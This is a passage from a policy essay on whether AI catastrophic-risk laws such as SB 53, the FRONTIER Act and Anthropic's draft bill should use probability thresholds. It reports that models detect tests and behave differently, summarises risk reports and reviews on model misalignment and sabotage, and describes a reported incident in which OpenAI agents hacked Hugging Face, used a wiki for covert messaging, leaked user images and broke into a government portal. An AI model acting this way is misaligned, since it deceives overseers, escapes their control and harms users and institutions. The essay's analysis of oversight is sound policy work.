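3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 190 independent trials

and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%.

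Real misuse isn't a random sample of requests either. An attacker keeps trying until something works and may then publish it. A failure that turns up once in a million random prompts becomes close to certain once someone has found the right wording. Developers also hire people to break their safeguards. This is more realistic than random prompting, but the results depend on the testers' skill and how long they have, and it isn't obvious what n, the number of trials, should be.

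Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this had become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. More trials of the same kind would not help. Failure rates are more reliable for pumps than for AI models partly because a pump can't detect that it is being tested.

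Estimating expected harm requires knowing how costly failures are as well as how often they happen, and the cost may depend on a few extreme cases. Scheurer and Meinke, in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, describe 25,400 sessions in which AI agents wrote code at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. Two curves fit the data best, one that cuts off extreme losses and one that doesn't. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically lose about $10,000 on the first curve and $760,000 on the second.

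### Forecasts on both sides of 1%

When researchers can't get a probability from tests, they often ask people to estimate one. For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change in various scenarios. The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column subtracts the baseline, and the difference is only a rough guide to the risk that AI adds.

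| Scenario | Chance in 2028 | Rise above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| The same, but AI companies prevent jailbreaks and the law makes DNA suppliers screen customers and orders | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

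A law with a 1% threshold would not cover this danger at the baseline. It would cover the danger if AI could do either of these things, but not if safeguards were also in place. Without safeguards, the influenza scenario is above 1% if the law counts total risk and below 1% if it counts only the risk AI adds. All the answers concern AI in general and a very large epidemic. A law about one developer's models, with a floor of 50 casualties, would need a different estimate, which could be higher or lower.

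Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By the median expert's estimate, that should have raised the annual risk to about 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that when the institute later asked 77 people a very similar question, the median was again 0.3%. This group consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, so the difference may partly reflect who was asked. People may also expect a test result to matter more before it happens than they think it does afterwards. In either case, a regulator could not safely take the 1.5% from the first study and apply it once a model passed the test.

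The forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Ten years without such an outbreak would not show who was right, because the probability of that happening would be 99.95% if the low figure were correct and about 90% if the high one were.

### Who forecasts better

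Parry and colleagues could at least check their forecasters' predictions against the result of an experiment. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

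The median virologist had predicted 40% with AI and 30% without. Superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%, which were much closer but still too high. The groups of forecasters were small, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better in general. It does suggest that knowing how to do laboratory work doesn't make someone good at predicting whether a novice can.

After seeing the result, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed. The forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, which may explain some of the agreement.

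The trial doesn't justify a much larger change. Its percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the novices' success rate without the trial detecting it. Newer models may also help more. When the forecasters imagined a repeat in which half the AI group succeeded, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose to 1.3%, back above the threshold.

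In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters disagreed sharply about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Participants discussed their reasons in mixed groups and could revise their answers, but the gap hardly closed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as the best available and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use others, though it acknowledges substantial disagreement about biological risk too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is more sceptical of the evidence available to forecasters, and describes existing studies of AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative.

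A disagreement this large doesn't always change how a law applies. The two extinction forecasts come to about 0.04% and 0.005% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Both are far below a flat 1% threshold and thousands of times above Stuart Russell's more lenient limit of one in 100 million, so either rule would give the same result whichever group was right. The disagreement does change the result when the threshold lies between the estimates, as it does for epidemics.

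The design of a survey can also make its answers hard to use in law. The research group MIT FutureTech ran a Delphi study, in which experts normally revise their answers after seeing how others answered. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030. One level covers 1 to 99 casualties, so SB 53's 50-person floor falls in the middle of it. No level covers financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Over five years, one point is equivalent to an annual chance of about 0.2%, so an expert using whole points could express an annual chance of 1%, as about five points, but not model B's 0.01%. The group also averaged the answers, which can produce a figure that no expert gave. If 19 experts gave a catastrophe zero points and one gave it 40, the average would be two.

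### Modelling an attack step by step

Analysts can estimate the parts of an overall probability separately instead of asking for a single figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose six steps for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to measure risk as other dangerous industries do.

1. The analysts choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. One might be a criminal gang that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom.
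2. They build a model of each scenario from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage of the attack, and the damage if it does.
3. They estimate these numbers for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. They choose evidence of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a hacking test.
5. Experts estimate how a model with a given score would change each number. They give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their reasons, and then answer again.
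6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which produces a range for the total.

The result can take a form a law could use, such as a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year. But multiplying uncertain numbers increases the uncertainty. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. A central estimate of 1% would then have a range of about 0.1% to 9%.

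Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because each scenario needed about 50 estimates from every expert, the experts worked on only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model simulating five different experts.

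The human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did on the scenario that both groups estimated, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. A few very high possibilities pulled the average of the human estimates above the middle half of the range. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without noticing. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable model than from a weaker one, though the instructions implied that the more capable one could do everything the weaker one could.

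Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Even their ranges may be too narrow. The experts gave their uncertainty about average damage, which tends to miss rare, enormous losses. The method also leaves out kinds of attack nobody has thought of, as well as new defences, which would lower the true figure.

The method does show where people disagree. If two experts differ because one expects 50 gangs and the other 500, police records might settle the matter, but if they only answer "0.1%" and "1%", there is nothing to check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces how a dangerous capability could lead to harm, but does not estimate how likely each step is. Mapping the steps this way can help a developer see where to put a safeguard, but not whether a risk is above 1%.

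GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert opinion to estimate the risk of biological attacks. If AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which equals the hypothetical threshold. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so an expected-harm limit would depend as much on the death toll as on the probability. Six specialists and five superforecasters gave similar median estimates, with a lot of uncertainty. Luca Righetti, who built the model, also worked on the 2025 forecasting study, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

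### What developers and their reviewers can defend

Companies have mostly avoided giving numbers. None of the 12 safety frameworks that SaferAI rated in December 2025 combines a probability with a severity, and all scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The rating covers published commitments, so a company could have undisclosed internal estimates.

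Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments about its own risk, largely in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting against human intentions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that a severe and pervasive fault in a model's aims is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice, and that catastrophic harm from such a fault is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

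Readers could turn those words into very different numbers. Taking them to mean 5% and 60% gives a 2% chance of a dangerous fault that safeguards might not contain, while taking them to mean 0.5% and 80% gives 0.1%. Official scales also differ. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, and the UN's climate panel uses it for anything up to 10%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 version did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers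 agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it removed nothing. Given their verdict, whether a probability clause covered the models would depend on its wording. The models might have fallen outside a rule based on a best estimate of the risk, but a rule requiring an evaluator to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% would probably have covered them.

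### The case for leaving the probability out

If nobody can reliably say whether a model is above or below the 1% threshold, a legislature could base the law on the size of the harm or on what the model can do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general argument of this kind in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can describe the outcomes but not their probabilities.

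When probabilities can be estimated, Sunstein wants regulators to use expected harm and give catastrophes their full weight, because people tend to neglect disasters they have never seen and a disaster can cause further damage as its effects spread through society. When probabilities can't be estimated, he thinks regulators may sometimes follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but they should still consider the precaution's costs and the dangers it creates. A definition based on maximin would cover any credible way a model could cause mass deaths, however unlikely.

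Sunstein himself raised one of the main objections to broader versions of the principle, that precautions carry risks too. Holding back a model might delay a vaccine or let a less careful developer take the lead. If the worst outcome of releasing the model and the worst outcome of holding it back are both catastrophic, maximin gives little guidance.

The economist John Harsanyi objected that under maximin, only the worst case of each option matters. In his example, a person must choose between a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, a person following maximin would take the dull job however safe flying is, though few people would make decisions this way.

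AI risk is also probably not uncertain in Knight's strict sense. The middle half of the epidemic forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. That range is extremely wide, but hardly anyone in it would accept a figure of 30%, and treating the probability as wholly unknown discards that information. Anyone applying a rule about "credible" disasters must still reject the far-fetched ones, which is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

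These objections are stronger against a prohibition than against a definition that only requires developers to examine a danger. Examining an unlikely danger burdens a developer far less than giving up a useful model.

Capabilities can produce similar disputes, even though they look easier to measure. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR, which this time had extensive non-public data, thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research.

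### An estimate that nobody writes down

Developers make judgments about probability even when the law doesn't mention it. A developer that requires its filters to stop 95% of dangerous requests instead of 99.9% lets through 50 times as many, and has accepted some level of risk whether or not anybody calculated it. Raman and colleagues point out that capability tests can also contain an unstated tolerance for risk. SaferAI adds, in its rating of the frameworks, that outsiders find it hard to challenge an unstated tolerance or to notice when a company weakens it.

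This is a good reason to make companies disclose their estimates, but a weaker reason to put a 1% threshold in the definition, because making an unreliable estimate legally decisive doesn't make it more reliable. Raman and colleagues themselves warn that, without guidance from regulators, estimates for rare disasters may give only a very broad range rather than a clear line.

A regulator could ask for the range. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US federal government make insurers estimate the cost of the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so Congress required them to offer the cover and had the government share very large losses.

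The comparison works better for severity than for probability. An insurer can estimate the damage from a particular bomb at a particular address by looking up the buildings and people it insures nearby, without knowing whether anyone will plant the bomb. Insurers must also price the cover, which implies some view of the probability, but the price need not reflect the largest losses if the government will pay much of them.

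The exercise, like agency guidance, could still give every developer the same scenarios and assumptions about attackers. The regulator could then require low, central and high estimates for each scenario, with reasons for each estimate.

A fixed threshold would still be hard to apply if developers reported ranges. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a developer honestly reports a range of 0.05% to 4%. The law would cover the model if the developer had to show that the risk is below 1%, but not if the regulator had to show that it is above 1%. With ranges as wide as the current ones, the burden of proof would decide more cases than the threshold.

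A required range can give the regulator something to check before a disaster. A developer might assume that five groups a year will seek help with a biological weapon and that its filters will stop 99% of their requests. If its monitoring finds 40 groups in the first year, or outside testers get past the filters one time in ten, the estimate is wrong and the developer has to revise it.

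## Matching the definition to the legal duty

The harm from an unreliable risk estimate depends on how the law uses it. If a developer overestimates a danger in a disclosure report, its staff waste some time. If the government makes the same mistake when deciding whether to block a model, millions of people may lose a tool they rely on. Yet American drafters tend to write one definition of catastrophic risk and use it for several duties. Two federal proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, would apply the familiar 50-casualty threshold to the power to block models.

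### What each mistake costs

The Hand formula can test a government's action as well as a company's precaution. The action breaks even when the probability of a disaster equals

cost of the action ÷ harm it would prevent if the disaster were coming

The table applies this to three actions. The costs and the shares of harm prevented are invented, and each death counts as $13 million. The model provides $20 billion in benefits a year, so losing it for 90 days costs about $5 billion.

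| Action | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Break-even chance of 60 deaths | Break-even chance of 1,000,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger and publish a summary | $200,000 | 10% | 0.26% | 1 in 6.5 million |
| Require a better filter for 90 days | $10 million | 90% | 1.4% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Suspend the model for 90 days | $5 billion | 100% | Never worthwhile | 1 in 2,600 |

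Model A from the earlier comparison has a 2% chance each year of contributing to 60 deaths, and model B has a 0.01% chance each year of contributing to a million. Both are well above the break-even point for an assessment. Over 90 days, A's chance is about 0.5% and B's is about 1 in 40,000. On these figures, a regulator should require the filter for B but not for A and should suspend neither model, and no single probability threshold would lead to all of these decisions.

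The calculation leaves out whether a mistake can be reversed, and including this would favour blocking. The government can lift a mistaken suspension after a few weeks, even if customers have left by then, but it can't reverse a million deaths. Someone who gives extra weight to irreversible harm would suspend model B at a lower probability than the table suggests.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

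The text of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives) takes most of its definition from SB 53, including the casualty and damage floors. The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan) gives the casualty floor as "50+", which is one lower than the floor in the bill.

The bill changes the first of SB 53's pathways in two ways. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help someone make, so it could cover an attack in which a person used a model to write software that shuts down a power grid. SB 53 does not cover such an attack. The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available", which could be narrower. A model that coaches a novice through published laboratory methods is giving expert-level help, but its developer could argue that every step was already public.

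Developers would use this definition in their safety frameworks, in the report that accompanies each new model, and in the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that the largest developers would send to the Commerce Department. For these duties, a definition that is too broad mostly takes up staff time, while one that is too narrow can leave a danger unexamined. The developer also has most of the evidence, so it makes sense to require it to explain why it left a danger out. The bill would let a new under secretary for AI security set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include such explanations.

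### Reporting incidents

A developer reporting an incident doesn't need to estimate how likely it was, because it has already happened. The FRONTIER Act lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, but developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, without SB 53's requirement that the incident cause death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer would still count only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

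LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in summer 2026. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also used a German wiki as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, but under the FRONTIER Act, both that attack and the Medicare break-in would almost certainly count as losses of control. It is less clear whether the image leak would count, because an ordinary software fault could also cause such a leak.

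The developer would have 72 hours to report, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The developer therefore could not wait to report until it had proved what happened. This is sensible when a false alarm takes an official only an hour to read.

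The bill could still produce too many false alarms. It does not define "loss of control" or set a minimum severity for it, so a company might have to report an agent that ignored a stop command for ten seconds. Hundreds of reports like that could make a serious one easy to miss. A drafter could let companies report minor incidents in a monthly batch, which would separate them from urgent ones without bringing back a casualty threshold.

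### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability also begins after the event. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim has to prove the harm and what caused it, but not that the harm was likely or that the company was careless. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill based on strict liability.

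Probability still affects what the company does before any harm occurs. Suppose a model has a 0.1% annual chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and a court would award $13 million for each death. The company's expected liability is $13 million a year, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger. In this way strict liability works like an expected-harm rule, except that the company makes the estimate and loses money if it is too low. Strict liability also doesn't need a 50-casualty floor, so model C's 200 separate deaths a year would count in full if plaintiffs could show what caused them.

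The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. At the same rate, damages for a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, and a company with $20 billion could pay only about 0.15% of that. Once the damages bankrupt the company, further deaths cost its owners nothing more. Insurance could extend the incentive somewhat, but no insurer could cover $13 trillion.

The FRONTIER Act would also protect the outside verifiers who assess the largest developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally use. This may persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but the main penalty for a careless verifier would then be losing its licence.

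Anthropic once preferred to rely on consequences after harm. In its 2024 letter about SB 1047, it recommended "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", as quoted by a commenter in the discussion of *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. By June 2026 the company had changed its position in a policy framework, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

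### Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order and face review later. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if there isn't time.

The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A court may suspend a provisional order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional, so a mistaken order can harm the developer and its users for up to 45 days.

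At the hearing, the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A federal court can later overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that standard ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, rather than deciding for themselves how dangerous the model is.

Several provisions limit the harm a mistaken order could do. An order can be limited to some users, some uses or one way of reaching the model, and it can apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. The required filter in the table is an order of this kind. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. The secretary must also send a copy to Congress within three days. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million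 a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a developer from making a trivial change and releasing the model under another name. It could also block a safer successor whose own risk nobody has assessed, unless the secretary wrote an exception into the order.

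### Anthropic's October draft

Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill and published it on October 16, 2026. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model can be blocked only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the usual casualty or damage floor, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

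The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
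|---|---|---|
| Who orders the block | Commerce secretary | Federal judge |
| Likelihood wording | Foreseeable and material, and "present or impending" | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Role of the courts | Check whether the secretary acted reasonably | Decide every question afresh |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Evaluator finds an imminent risk | Tells the secretary within 72 hours | Tells the department within 72 hours |

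A company spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but that is only partly true of the blocking test. The framework referred to a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, which need not be imminent, so the October wording looks narrower. It also left out things Anthropic supports, as the company acknowledged.

According to Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a Chinese business report, the framework would regulate only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion a year on research. Huxiu counts five such companies. It also says that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the draft's test for blocking.

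That last observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test is about what a model might do next, and an incident that hurts nobody can still reveal a much greater danger. But Commerce would have had to use an attack like the one on Hugging Face to persuade a judge that an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage was both foreseeable and imminent.

### The objections

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft tells judges to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The case can't succeed without an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties, so a defender could argue that the judge has already considered the danger. But that finding only establishes a minimum, which a risk of 51 injuries and a risk of a million deaths both satisfy. If the judge then weighs only the harm of blocking the model, they have no basis for treating the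 two cases differently. The table shows how much the cases should differ.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the legal research institute LawAI, criticised the rules for evaluators. He argued that without licensing or standards, evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

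This matters for blocking because the evaluator may be the government's main source of evidence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably give the government its only view inside the lab. Commerce would still have to build its own detailed case, and the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator.

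Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Hashim adds that it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model.

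Anthropic has reason to worry about government power, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. Huxiu traces the limit on other agencies to that dispute. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit, which binds even the president but applies only when the stated reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to punish a company could try to give a different reason.

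### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He wrote, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He said the power was substantial and needed guarding against abuse, but that the test should not be too strict for the government to meet in a real emergency. He added that the harm threshold came from California law, would not protect companies from liability, and should probably be re-evaluated.

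Cimino's firmest promise was that Anthropic would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. California has a direct interest in this because recommendations published there in November 2026 deal with emergency shutdown. Cimino offered only further discussion of the blocking test. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

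A law could require every frontier developer to be able to shut its models down quickly, and to practise doing so, regardless of how likely a disaster is. This precaution is fairly cheap, and users lose nothing until a model is shut down. The law would need a test of likelihood only for the decision to order a shutdown.

Cimino compared the draft's court procedure with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. He wants the government to do the same with AI, stopping the model first and arguing about it afterwards. He thinks officials already did this with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, but so haphazardly that they damaged relations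 with allies.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about speed, because a three-week hearing is too slow to stop an agent that can copy itself within a day. But the need for speed doesn't determine who should decide. A judge could issue a short temporary order on limited evidence and require much more before extending it, which would protect the public during the emergency and the developer afterwards.

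### Why "imminent" is not a probability

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model next week. Experts think there is a 40% chance that someone will use them to kill thousands of people, but probably not for five years. Now suppose an AI agent has escaped and reached the control system of a chemical plant. It could cause a deadly leak within the hour, but the chance that it will is only 1 in 10,000. The danger from the published weights is much more likely than the leak, but less immediate.

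For a blocking power, the time left to prevent a harm matters more than the time until it happens. A judge who reads "imminent" as "soon" might stop the agent but let the developer publish the weights, even though next week is the last chance to prevent that more likely disaster. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

The federal workplace safety law that Cimino seems to have had in mind handles this fairly well. Its emergency power covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove them. The words "reasonably be expected" address likelihood apart from timing. An AI law could similarly use a test of whether the harm might occur, or become impossible to prevent, before ordinary procedures could deal with it. That wording would cover both the weights and the agent, and the law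 could set the required likelihood separately.

A judge could also confuse the burden of proof with the probability of harm. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that a model's safeguards have a serious hole, and such a hole would create a 2% chance of mass deaths in the next month. The government has met the usual civil standard, because it has to show only that the hole is more likely than not to exist, not that the deaths are more likely than not to happen. If the law required clear and convincing evidence, 60% would probably not be enough, even though the overall chance of mass deaths would still be 1.2%. A statute that says only "imminent risk" leaves the judge to work this out in an emergency.

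### One definition or several tests

A law can include likelihood in a single definition that applies to every duty, or define catastrophic risk broadly and give each duty its own test. A single definition is simpler because companies learn one rule and courts can use a decision about one duty to interpret the others. Three states already use similar wording, so a federal law that copied it would require little new paperwork.

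However, the duties then affect one another, because courts usually assume that a term has the same meaning throughout a statute. If a judge ruled that a 0.5% risk is not "material" because suspending a popular model over it seemed excessive, developers could also leave 0.5% risks out of their disclosures, even though disclosing them takes little effort.

A single definition can also discourage developers from reporting risks candidly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A developer that reports a catastrophic risk from a model already in use has admitted that the risk is foreseeable, material and above the harm floor. On a literal reading, the secretary then has little left to prove, so a cautious lawyer would tell the company to describe the risk as immaterial.

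Changing the harm floor also becomes harder. California's AB 1 would lower it to one casualty, which would change what developers have to assess. The same change to the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend a model over a foreseeable risk of injuring one person. People who want wider disclosure could get it only by also accepting a much wider power to block models.

Separate tests avoid these problems:

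| Duty | What brings it into effect | Likelihood test | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and disclosure | A possible incident above the harm floor | Every step is credible | Developer justifies leaving a danger out |
| Incident reporting | An event on a list | None | Developer reports on a reasonable belief |
| Liability | Actual harm | None | Victim proves the harm and its cause |
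| Blocking | A possible incident above the harm floor | High enough, given the harm, to justify this particular order | Government, with less evidence needed for a short first order |

The FRONTIER Act already makes part of this separation, since its incident list mostly doesn't use the casualty floor and its emergency power adds the word "imminent". Congress could complete the separation by removing "foreseeable and material" from the shared definition and adding a likelihood test to the emergency power.

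Separate tests would also have drawbacks. Lobbyists and companies would have more wording to weaken or dispute. A legislature might agree on broad disclosure but set the blocking test so high that nobody could meet it, which is what Calvin fears from Anthropic's draft. With a single definition, legislators who want a weak blocking power have to weaken disclosure as well, and the public may be more likely to notice.

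If a numerical probability belongs anywhere in these laws, the strongest case is for putting it in the blocking test, because wrong decisions in either direction do the most harm there. The FRONTIER Act would allow the number to be set outside the statute. The secretary can publish methods for judging whether a risk is imminent and catastrophic, and must then apply them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order. Those methods could include probability bands that are lower for greater possible harms, and lower for a partial restriction than for a full suspension. A provisional order would not have to wait for the assessment. Anthropic's draft has no obvious equivalent. Hashim reports that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so judges would have to decide the required likelihood case by case.
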